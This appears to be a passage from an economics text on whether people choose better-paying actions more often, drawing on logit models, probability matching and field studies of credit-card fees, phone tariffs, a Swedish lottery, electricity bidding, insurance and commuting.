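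The value of c does change what mistakes cost. If the other player chooses 150, choosing 160 costs 10c and choosing 140 costs 10(1 − c). When c is 0.25, these costs are 2.5 and 7.5, and when c is 0.75, they are reversed. A logit player with λ = 0.2 would choose 10 too high 2.7 times as often as 10 too low when c is 0.25, and the reverse when c is 0.75. The other player would then adjust to these errors, pushing efforts further in the same direction.

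In the experiment, people chose lower efforts when effort cost more, and a logit-style model with a single noise parameter was consistent with average behaviour in the final rounds. This is good evidence that the cost of errors affects play, but it does not show that people make errors when choosing. A player who maximizes expected payoff perfectly but is unsure what the other will do will also choose a lower effort when effort costs more.

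### Multiplying every payoff

Under the logit rule, multiplying every payoff by the same number above 1 has the same effect as raising λ, so play should change with the stakes. Some studies of centipede and ultimatum games found such a change, but in 2000 Richard McKelvey, Thomas Palfrey and Roberto Weber found none in asymmetric matching pennies.

If frequencies stay the same when payoffs quadruple, the fitted λ must fall to a quarter of its old value. A researcher who estimates λ in a game played for cents therefore cannot assume that the same value will hold when the game is played for dollars. People seem to judge a payoff difference relative to the other amounts in the game rather than by its absolute size. This would explain why raising one payoff changes behaviour in matching pennies while raising them all together does not.

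The result does not affect the ranking of actions within each game. A player who chooses the better action 70 percent of the time at both payoff scales satisfies payoff monotonicity at both.

Very high stakes do little to reduce some well-known errors of reasoning. In an experiment published in 2023 by Benjamin Enke and co-authors, 1,236 students in Nairobi worked on tasks known to produce four biases, including anchoring on irrelevant numbers and neglecting how common something is when judging evidence about it. Some students earned nothing for correct answers, some earned ordinary laboratory amounts and some could earn very large ones. The largest amounts made students take 40 percent longer, but their answers improved only slightly or not at all.

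The students evidently tried harder, so lack of effort cannot explain most of their errors. If most people give the same wrong answer to a question and a larger prize barely changes their answers, the wrong answer remains the most common one however large the prize. The biased person choosing between red and blue, by contrast, gave up her favourite once it cost her enough, because she knew what each colour paid. Someone who does not see that her answer is wrong does not know that it is costing her money, so a larger prize gives her no reason to change it.

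### Pay and practice in guessing tasks

Probability matching, in which people guess each of two lights about as often as it comes on, can look just like a logit response. If one light comes on 70 percent of the time and a correct guess earns the same prize for either light, a logit rule with the right λ also produces a 70/30 split. Raising both prizes equally would distinguish the two rules. A strict matcher would still guess the common light 70 percent of the time, while the logit player would guess it 85 percent of the time if the prizes doubled and 99 percent if they increased fivefold.

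In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) gave people large financial incentives, regular and meaningful feedback, and long training. In each of three experiments, large proportions of participants learned to choose the better option all or nearly all the time. All three factors contributed, so probability matching is not a fixed limit on what people can learn.

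*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016), however, found that matching persisted with monetary stakes, even where there was no pattern to exploit. Many matchers agreed that always choosing the likelier outcome was the better strategy once someone described it to them. Matchers also did worse than maximizers on a test of whether people check their first intuition. They seem to have failed to think of the better strategy rather than rejected it, which would explain why feedback helps.

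Knowledge of probability may not be enough to stop people from randomizing. Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021), in *To maximize or randomize?*, found that people who had taken courses in probability and statistics randomized more, as did people who thought they had found a pattern.

Matching already satisfies payoff monotonicity when the prizes are equal, so pay and practice in these tasks change only how much more often people choose the better-paying action. A researcher who tested only for monotonicity would find no improvement.

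### Becoming consistent without feedback

People can also become more consistent just by facing the same choices again. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, asked 308 people in Britain and Germany to choose from 15 sets of money lotteries, five times each, and told them nothing about the outcomes. Expected utility theory lets people value money in their own way, as long as they weight those values by their probabilities. In the last round, 40 percent of participants made choices that fitted the theory exactly, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a fifth made choices that fitted it across all 75 decisions.

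Some of the remaining inconsistency may not be error, because someone who is indifferent between two lotteries can switch between them without making a mistake. About half of the people who were consistent throughout revealed that they were indifferent between at least two lotteries.

People can become more consistent without choosing the option with the higher average payoff more often. Suppose a cautious person chooses a sure 9 over an even chance of 20 or nothing six times in ten at first, and ten times in ten after practice. Her choices are now consistent, but she never chooses the option with the higher average. Better evidence for payoff monotonicity comes from pairs in which one lottery has at least as good a chance of paying any given amount or more, and a better chance for some amounts. Anyone who wants more money should prefer that lottery, whatever her attitude to risk. Dohmen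 and Gerasimou found that fewer people violated this requirement in the last round than in the first.

### Sensitivity depends on the game

If choices in some games are harder than in others, a single λ will not fit them all. In 2025 Jian-Qiao Zhu, Joshua Peterson, Benjamin Enke and Thomas Griffiths published a study of more than 90,000 choices in over 2,400 computer-generated two-player matrix games. People were playing each game for the first time. A neural network predicted their choices better than leading theories did. The researchers then built a simpler model from the network, in which sensitivity to payoffs and the ability to reason about the other player could vary with the game, and found that both depended on the game's complexity.

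Suppose λ is 0.1 in an easy game and 0.03 in a complicated one. A lead of 10 points gives the better action a probability of 73 percent in the easy game, while a lead of 20 points gives it only 65 percent in the complicated game. People would then choose the better action less often in the game where its lead is twice as large. This would violate cyclic monotonicity, which Melo and colleagues tested across games and which requires the distribution of errors to stay the same. The better action would still be the more common choice in each game.

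Other research is consistent with this. Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Choice Difficulty*, cite work on more than 30 experiments by Enke and co-authors that links weaker responses to people's own uncertainty about what they should do. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* attributes roughly half of the noise in its coordination games to small errors in working out what actions are worth.

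Chambers and colleagues prove that how often people get a choice wrong can be a misleading measure of how hard it is. Randomness in choice, confidence in having chosen correctly, and the average payoff a person achieves can rank two situations differently.

For example, suppose a risky option pays 1 more than a safe one 90 percent of the time and 20 less the rest of the time. One person recognizes every good occasion for taking the risk but mistakes 40 percent of the bad ones for good. She makes the right choice 96 percent of the time and earns 0.1 more on average than she would by always choosing the safe option. Another person recognizes every bad occasion but mistakes 20 percent of the good ones for bad. She is right 82 percent of the time, yet earns 0.72 more on average than the safe option pays. Both choose sensibly given what they can tell. Chambers and colleagues suggest asking people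 how much they would need to be paid to switch to the other option. In their model, the answers reveal how much a person's understanding is worth to her.

### Telling noise from bias

Some apparent biases may be noise. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, argue that people reason about probability correctly but with random errors, which do not always average out. Suppose someone estimates how common an event is by going through her memories, and misreads one in ten. If the event occurred in 5 percent of cases, she will count it on average in 14 percent, because far more non-events are misread as events than the reverse. She would then accept a sure loss of 2 to avoid a 5 percent risk of losing 20, even though the average loss from that risk is only 1.

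Costello and Watts support their account by combining judgements in ways that should cancel such errors. In data from two experiments, these combinations came very close to the values probability theory requires. But noise in a judgement can reverse how a person ranks two actions, and larger payoffs will not correct this unless they also make people judge more carefully.

A simple way to look for bias is to reverse which option is better. Psychologists have found that people often prefer an urn with more winning tickets even when it offers a smaller chance of winning, such as 9 in 100 rather than 1 in 10. Dale, Rudski and colleagues (2007), in *Innumeracy and incentives*, also offered choices in which the urn with more winning tickets was the better one. If people err equally often in both versions, the errors look like noise. If they err in 40 percent of choices when the urn with more winning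 tickets is worse and 10 percent when it is better, they have a bias towards large numbers, although they still choose the better urn more often in both versions.

*Noise and Bias*, presented in 2026, models people as sometimes comparing values imprecisely and sometimes using a shortcut. Its two experiments, on judgements of probability and on people's special liking for sure outcomes, suggest that neither imprecision nor shortcuts alone can explain how people behave.

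In such a mixture, a modest bias can lead people to choose the worse action more often than the better one, even when noise alone would not. Suppose a person uses a shortcut one time in five, and it always leads her to the worse of two actions. The rest of the time she compares the payoffs, which are so close that she errs 40 percent of the time. Overall, she chooses the worse action 52 percent of the time. If a larger payoff difference cuts her error rate when comparing payoffs to 10 percent, that share falls to 28 percent. If she used the shortcut more than half the time, she would choose the worse action more often however large the payoff difference, unless a larger difference also led her to stop using the shortcut.

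## Evidence from consumers, investors, farmers and firms

To test whether people outside the laboratory choose better-paying actions more often, a researcher has to know what the options they turned down would have paid. Ordinary records seldom contain this. A shop's accounts show its profit at the price it charged, but not at the price it rejected. Hindsight can also mislead. Someone who insures her house and has no fire has lost the premium, but that doesn't make the insurance a mistake.

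Researchers have avoided the problem in a few settings, where one option is worse whatever happens or where the rules of a lottery or a tariff determine what every option would have paid. Otherwise they have to estimate the missing payoffs from a model of the market, so their answer depends on the model.

Most of these studies test whether people do better with experience. Improvement does not imply monotonicity, because someone can improve for years and still choose the worse option most of the time.

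### Credit-card fees

A credit-card holder who has the money to pay her bill gains almost nothing by paying late, and she is charged a fee. *Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) uses three years of data on about 128,000 American accounts. The fee was $30 or $35 for paying late or going over the credit limit, and 3 percent of the amount, with a $5 minimum, for withdrawing cash. The table shows the share of accounts that paid each fee in a given month, adjusted for spending, borrowing and credit scores.

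| Fee | New accounts | After one year | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash advance | 42% | 27% | 8% |
| Late payment | 27% | 19% | 7% |
| Over the limit | 11% | 5% | 1% |

Most customers avoided each fee even in the first months, so average behaviour already fitted payoff monotonicity. Experience made the majority larger.

Customers who had paid a late fee one month were 40 percent less likely than average to pay one the next month. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the effect of a fee shrinks by 10 to 20 percent a month, which would halve it in three to seven months. After a year it had almost disappeared.

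Customers who had paid a fee two years earlier were about 20 percent more likely than average to pay one now, because some people are consistently more careless than others. For instance, if a fifth of customers never pay fees, the rest pay them 25 percent more often than average. These lasting differences partly hide the effect of a recent fee, so the 40 percent figure probably understates that effect.

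Fees could also fall over time if people tended to open accounts during financial trouble that later eased. But credit scores hardly varied with the age of the account, and customers who paid fees did not stop using their cards. After a late fee, they were especially likely to pay the next bill more than two weeks early, which suggests that they had noticed the fee. Agarwal and colleagues had no record of what customers knew or believed, though, and call their findings "suggestive correlations".

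Higher-income customers learned more than twice as fast as lower-income ones and forgot at about a third of the rate. Many people evidently kept paying the fees. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet and colleagues (2014), in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, found that the fee limits in a 2009 American law cut borrowing costs by 1.7 percent of balances a year, and by more than 5.5 percent for customers with the lowest credit scores. The limits would have saved people little if they had already learned from experience to avoid the fees.

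The same fading occurs with insurance. Agarwal and colleagues cite research by Justin Gallagher, who found that more American households buy flood insurance after a local flood, but that take-up returns to its old level over about eight years. Unless flood risk rises and falls in the same way, these households are responding to recent experience rather than to the expected payoff of insurance.

### Telephone plans

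In 1986 a telephone company in Kentucky ran an experiment with its prices for local calls. In the spring every customer paid a flat charge of $18.70 a month. In the autumn they could keep that tariff or switch to a measured one, which priced each call individually and cost $14.02 a month, including $5 of calls. *Rational Attention in a Repeated Decision Problem*, by Miravete and Palacios-Huerta, uses data on about 2,500 customers in Louisville.

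A researcher who knows how much someone telephoned can calculate their bill under each tariff. The measured tariff was cheaper for anyone whose calls came to less than $9.68 at the measured prices. Switching to it could save at most $4.68 a month, but a heavy user who chose it by mistake could lose much more.

In *Choosing the Wrong Calling Plan?*, Miravete finds that customers' expectations of their own use played a major role in which tariff they chose. He therefore disagrees with economists, who had often taken a preference for flat rates as a sign of irrationality. Suppose a customer chooses the measured tariff because she expects to make $8 of calls, but she makes $12 of calls instead. She pays $21.02, which is more than the flat rate, even though the measured tariff would have been cheaper if she had made the calls she expected.

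Miravete and Palacios-Huerta (2014), in *Consumer Inertia, Choice Dependence, and Learning from Experience*, found that customers mostly matched their tariff to their use and corrected such mistakes even though they had little to gain. This is good evidence against the idea that people learn only when the stakes are high. However, learning was easier here because the calculations were simple and customers received a new bill every month.

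Mobile-phone plans are harder to compare. *Cellular Service Demand* finds that customers don't know their own average usage when they first choose a plan. They learn about it and switch plans, but they also lose track of their remaining free minutes and make predictable mistakes because their initial beliefs are biased.

Knowing one's average use may not be enough to choose the cheaper plan. Suppose one plan costs $30 for 200 minutes and 40 cents for each extra minute, and another costs $40 for 400 minutes. Someone who talks for 100 minutes in half the months and 300 in the other half uses 200 on average. If she forgets how much her use varies, she expects to pay $30 on the first plan, but she will pay $50 on average, which is $10 more than the second plan would cost.

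### Copying winning numbers

In January 2007 the Swedish state gambling company started a daily lottery in which each player picked a whole number from 1 to 99,999. The player with the lowest number that nobody else had picked won at least 100,000 kronor, and a bet cost 10 kronor. A low number beats any higher one if nobody else picks it, but other players also have a reason to pick low numbers.

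Researchers know how many people picked each number, so they can calculate what every bet was worth. Let n be the average number of bets in a day and σ(k) the share of them on number k. If the number of bets follows a Poisson distribution, a bet on k wins with probability

π(k) = e^(−nσ(k)) × Π [1 − nσ(i)e^(−nσ(i))],

where the product runs over all numbers i below k. The first term is the chance that nobody else picks k. Each term in the product is the chance that a lower number does not have exactly one taker. In the symmetric equilibrium, a single bet has the same chance of winning whichever number it is on, and players choose low numbers more often than high ones. Like the tennis server's mix, those frequencies reflect no difference in payoffs.

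*Learning by Imitation in Games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2014) gives weekly figures for the first 49 days, when people placed about 54,000 bets a day.

| | Average number picked | Median number picked | Average winning number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 4,512 | 1,203 | 1,159 |
| Week 3 | 2,479 | 1,669 | 2,212 |
| Week 5 | 2,396 | 1,699 | 2,720 |
| Week 7 | 2,484 | 1,936 | 1,982 |
| Equilibrium | 2,595 | 2,542 | 2,595 |

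Wang and Östling report in *Field and Lab Convergence in Poisson LUPI Games* that players at first chose very low and very high numbers too often and avoided round ones. The overlap between their choices and the equilibrium frequencies rose from about 50 percent in the first week to 80 percent in the last. Even if everyone played the equilibrium, chance variation would keep the overlap at about 87 percent. *Testing Game Theory in the Field* (2011), which introduced the data, calls the convergence surprising, although a statistical test still rejects equilibrium in the last week.

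Reinforcement learning from players' own winnings can hardly explain this, because only 49 of some 2.6 million bets won the main prize in seven weeks. Mohlin and colleagues suggest that players instead picked numbers close to earlier winning ones, which the company publicized on television and on posters.

Number k wins with probability nσ(k)π(k), where nσ(k) is the average number of bets on k and π(k) is the chance that each one wins. Copying winners works in this game because a number that is a better bet than most has a larger share of the wins than of the bets, so people who copy winners will pick it more often. As in reinforcement learning, better actions gain share but need not be chosen more often than worse ones.

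This rule fitted the lottery data much better than equilibrium did, with less than half the squared error. But Mohlin and colleagues devised it after seeing the data and started it from the actual first-day choices. In a laboratory version with 99 numbers, where players learned only the winning number, play came close to equilibrium within about seven rounds, and the rule fitted barely better than equilibrium over all 49 rounds. *Learning by similarity-weighted imitation in winner-takes-all games* (Mohlin, Östling and Wang, 2020) reports that the rule also did well in three games that had not been used to develop it, which is a better test.

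Imitating winners is riskier when some actions are gambles. If one investor in a hundred makes a fortune from a strategy that ruins the other 99, someone who hears only about the winner may copy a strategy with a terrible average return.

### Bidding in a new electricity market

Firms should have more reason than lottery players to study their payoffs. In Britain, power stations earn money by standing ready to adjust their output quickly, which keeps the frequency of the electricity grid steady. Until November 2005 they received a regulated price for this. Since then each has set its own price every month, and the grid operator decides how much to buy from each. Doraszelski, Lewis and Pakes (2017), in *Just starting out*, studied the first six years after the change, in which 29 firms took part.

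At first, nobody knew how rivals would bid or how the operator would respond to higher prices. The average price rose from £3.10 per megawatt-hour to £7.20 by February 2007, fell to £4.80 by May 2009, and then stayed between £4.30 and £5.10. The price took three and a half to four years, or 42 to 48 monthly bids, to settle.

Firms could see their rivals' past bids and sales. While prices were falling, a form of fictitious play that gives more weight to recent months described their behaviour best, and it predicted bids noticeably better than Nash equilibrium. After prices settled, the two predicted bids about equally well.

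Doraszelski and colleagues also estimated demand and costs to calculate the bid that would have earned a firm the most each month. The table compares actual bids with these best bids for six of the ten largest firms.

| Firm | Months with a changed bid, out of 72 | Changes towards the best bid | Average distance from the best bid | Profit lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drax | 23 | 80% | 20% | 2.0% |
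| E.ON | 52 | 67% | 14% | 2.0% |
| RWE | 15 | 86% | 23% | 3.1% |
| Barking | 57 | 49% | 15% | 6.2% |
| SSE | 17 | 62% | 8% | 0.5% |
| Seabank | 9 | 89% | 20% | 8.2% |

When firms changed their bids, they usually moved in the right direction, but the size of a firm's losses did not predict when it would change them. Bids were often 20 percent away from the most profitable bid, yet most firms lost only a few percent of their profit, because profit changes little near its maximum. If being 20 percent out costs 2 percent of profit, being 10 percent out costs only about half a percent. RWE lost about £768,000 over six years, which may not have been enough to justify hiring someone to improve its bids. Drax hired a trader in 2006, and its revenue from this market more than tripled within a year, though prices were also rising.

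The agreement with equilibrium in the last phase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Doraszelski and colleagues estimated costs by assuming that firms' bids in that phase were right on average. The estimates therefore could not have shown firms persistently bidding too high or too low. The estimated costs are at least plausible, averaging £1.40 per megawatt-hour, a little below the old regulated price of about £1.70. The assumption also did not require prices to settle.

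Doraszelski and colleagues found at most a weak link between a firm's size and how often it moved in the right direction. Ali Hortaçsu and Steven Puller found a clearer difference in the Texas electricity market between 2001 and 2003, where firms with large stakes bid close to the best they could do and firms with small stakes did not.

### Options that can only lose

Researchers usually can't tell whether someone made a bad choice of health insurance, because they don't know how ill she expected to be. Some American employers have unintentionally removed this difficulty by offering a plan that is worse than another at any level of illness. Suppose two plans differ only in their yearly price and their deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurance starts to cover her costs. One has a deductible of $1,000, and the other has a deductible of $500 but costs $700 more a year. The lower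 deductible saves her at most $500, so the second plan leaves her worse off however ill she is.

Such menus are common. In *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, Liu and Sydnor (2022) looked at firms that offer both a high-deductible and a low-deductible plan. At roughly half of them, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of health needs, typically by more than $500 a year.

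In 2017 Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor examined the choices of 23,894 employees at one large firm where nearly every plan with a lower deductible was dominated in this way. Most employees chose a dominated plan, which cost them an extra 24 percent of their premiums. Most did not switch to a better plan the following year.

This violates maximization, but a majority of dominated choices does not by itself violate payoff monotonicity. If a menu offers four deductibles and the highest is always best, someone who picks at random will choose a dominated plan three times in four. In follow-up experiments, the researchers found that menu size was not the main reason for the mistakes. Many people seem to have assumed that a plan with a higher premium must be better value. If so, they chose according to the payoffs they expected, and a year of paying premiums did not correct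 their belief.

Savers also leave money unclaimed. *Links Between Puzzles in Household Finance* (2024) covers dominated health plans alongside another well-known error, contributing too little to a retirement account to get the full employer match. Younger workers may need the cash now, but James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian studied American employees over 59½, who could collect the match and withdraw their own contributions without penalty. At the average firm in their 2011 study, 36 percent of these employees still failed to claim the full match, losing 1.6 percent of their pay. A survey that explained the free money did not raise contributions significantly.

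Some admissions systems provide another test because applicants rank programmes and can never gain by misstating their preferences. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied an Israeli match for psychology degrees in which applicants could rank the same programme with and without a scholarship. About a fifth of those who had this choice ranked the unfunded place higher or left the funded one off their list. In Hungary, Shorrer and Sándor Sóvágó found that applicants gave up the chance of free tuition more often where free places were harder to get.

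In the retirement and Israeli cases, most people chose the better option, so the pooled choices contradict maximization but fit payoff monotonicity. The Hungarian result also suggests that mistakes are more common when they are less likely to matter. An applicant who expects to be turned down for a funded place loses little by leaving it out.

### The dispute over Medicare drug plans

Since 2006, older Americans have been able to buy prescription-drug insurance from competing private companies through Medicare, the public health programme, and they can change plans every year. Jonathan Ketcham and co-authors compared what people spent with what the cheapest available plan would have cost. Agarwal and colleagues report that overspending fell by about 55 percent in the second year, saving people $298 on average, and that four in five people did better than before.

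In 2016 Jason Abaluck and Jonathan Gruber reached the opposite conclusion from data through 2009. They found that the savings people missed grew over time, and saw little sign that individuals or successive groups of enrollees learned.

The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things. Suppose a woman's plan costs her $1,500 and the cheapest one would have cost $1,200. If her insurer then raises its premium by $150 and she stays, her overspending rises from $300 to $450, though she has become no worse at choosing. Falling prices could similarly make her look as if she had learned. Abaluck and Gruber therefore tried to separate changes in the plans on offer from changes in how people chose among them, and they attribute most of the growing losses to changes in the plans.

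That makes their test closer to the question of learning, but it relies on a model of what people ought to want. Ketcham, Nicolai Kuminoff and Christopher Powers objected that a plan that looks too expensive may offer something the model leaves out, such as better service. The earlier result may partly reflect chance. People who overspent most in the first year improved most in the second, but some of them had probably just needed drugs they could not have foreseen, and would have done better the next year without any learning.

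Both findings may be right for their periods. The first year was confusing for everyone, and people who had made large mistakes had good reason to switch. After that, someone who stayed in her plan could end up paying more than she needed to as prices changed, and her bill didn't show what the other plans would have cost.

### Better options that people had not tried

A strike closed parts of the London Underground in February 2014 and forced many commuters to travel another way. Shaun Larcom, Ferdinand Rauch and Tim Willems used travel-card records to follow people before and after the strike. About one in twenty of the affected commuters kept to a new route when it ended, even though commuters choose a route every working day and should get plenty of practice.

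These commuters had apparently been using an inferior route without knowing it. The effect was stronger where the Underground map, which is not to scale, distorts distances most. Someone who never tries the other route gets no information about it, however often she travels. Yet she might lose only half an hour once by trying a worse route, while a route that is five minutes faster each way would save her about 37 hours over 220 working days.

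Most commuters went back to their old routes after the strike, many of them presumably because they already had the best one. The strike is therefore evidence that a minority had explored too little, not that most commuters had chosen badly.

People can also try several options without noticing that they differ. Rema Hanna, Sendhil Mullainathan and Joshua Schwartzstein studied seaweed farmers in Indonesia, who grow their crop from small pieces, or pods, tied to lines. The farmers were experienced and paid attention to the spacing of the pods, but most could not say what size of pod they used. Trials on their own plots showed that pod size affected their income.

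Farmers who took part in the trials had access to the results, but they changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the connection between pod size and yield. A farmer who doesn't record pod size can't learn from her harvests which size pays more, even if she averages them correctly.

### Savers who follow their own returns

People can also learn the wrong lesson from personal experience. In 2009 James Choi, David Laibson, Brigitte Madrian and Andrew Metrick reported that American employees whose workplace retirement accounts had recently earned high or steady returns raised their saving rates more than colleagues whose accounts had done less well.

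Suppose two colleagues can invest in the same funds next year, but one has just earned 12 percent and the other 3 percent because they held different funds. Saving offers both the same future prospects, yet the first is likely to increase her contributions more. The researchers concluded that neither differences in income or investing skill nor a general rise in the market could explain the pattern.

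Agarwal and colleagues cite a similar finding by Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel that people forecasting the stock market give more weight to recent returns they have lived through than to older ones. In both cases people follow the payoffs they have experienced. If an employee should have been saving more anyway, a lucky year moves her towards the better choice, while an unlucky year discourages her from making it.

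### Feedback, frequency and exploration

The cases differ in how often people choose and in what they find out about the options they did not take.

| Setting | Frequency of choice | What people learn about other options | Movement towards better choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fees | Monthly | The fee is what they would have saved | Large, but partly fades |
| Telephone tariffs | Monthly | Their use, from which they can work out the other bill | Yes |
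| Swedish lottery | Daily | The winning number | Most of the way in seven weeks |
| Electricity bids | Monthly | Rivals' bids and sales | Yes, over about four years |
| Health plans at work | Yearly | Nothing, unless they do the sums | Little after a year |
| Medicare drug plans | Yearly | Nothing, unless they compare plans | Disputed |
| Commuting | Daily | Nothing until they try another route | A minority, after a strike |
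| Seaweed farming | Every crop | Harvests, but not the effect of pod size | Only after a summary |

People improve slowly at choosing insurance partly because they do it so rarely. Someone who chooses a health plan once a year would need 49 years to make as many choices as a daily lottery player makes in seven weeks. But the commuters and farmers had plenty of practice and still missed better options. Unlike the telephone customers, they did not find out from ordinary experience what they were missing. In learning models, whether people end up favouring the better action depends partly on how much weight they give to forgone payoffs, which they often can't see outside the laboratory.

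The comparison can't establish this on its own, because the settings also differ in stakes, difficulty and the people involved. The strike and the seaweed trials are better evidence because they changed what the same people knew while their options stayed much the same. Information alone was not enough in the case of the unclaimed retirement money. Employees who read about the free money had no new experience of losing it, whereas a customer charged a late fee loses $30 and may have known the rule all along.
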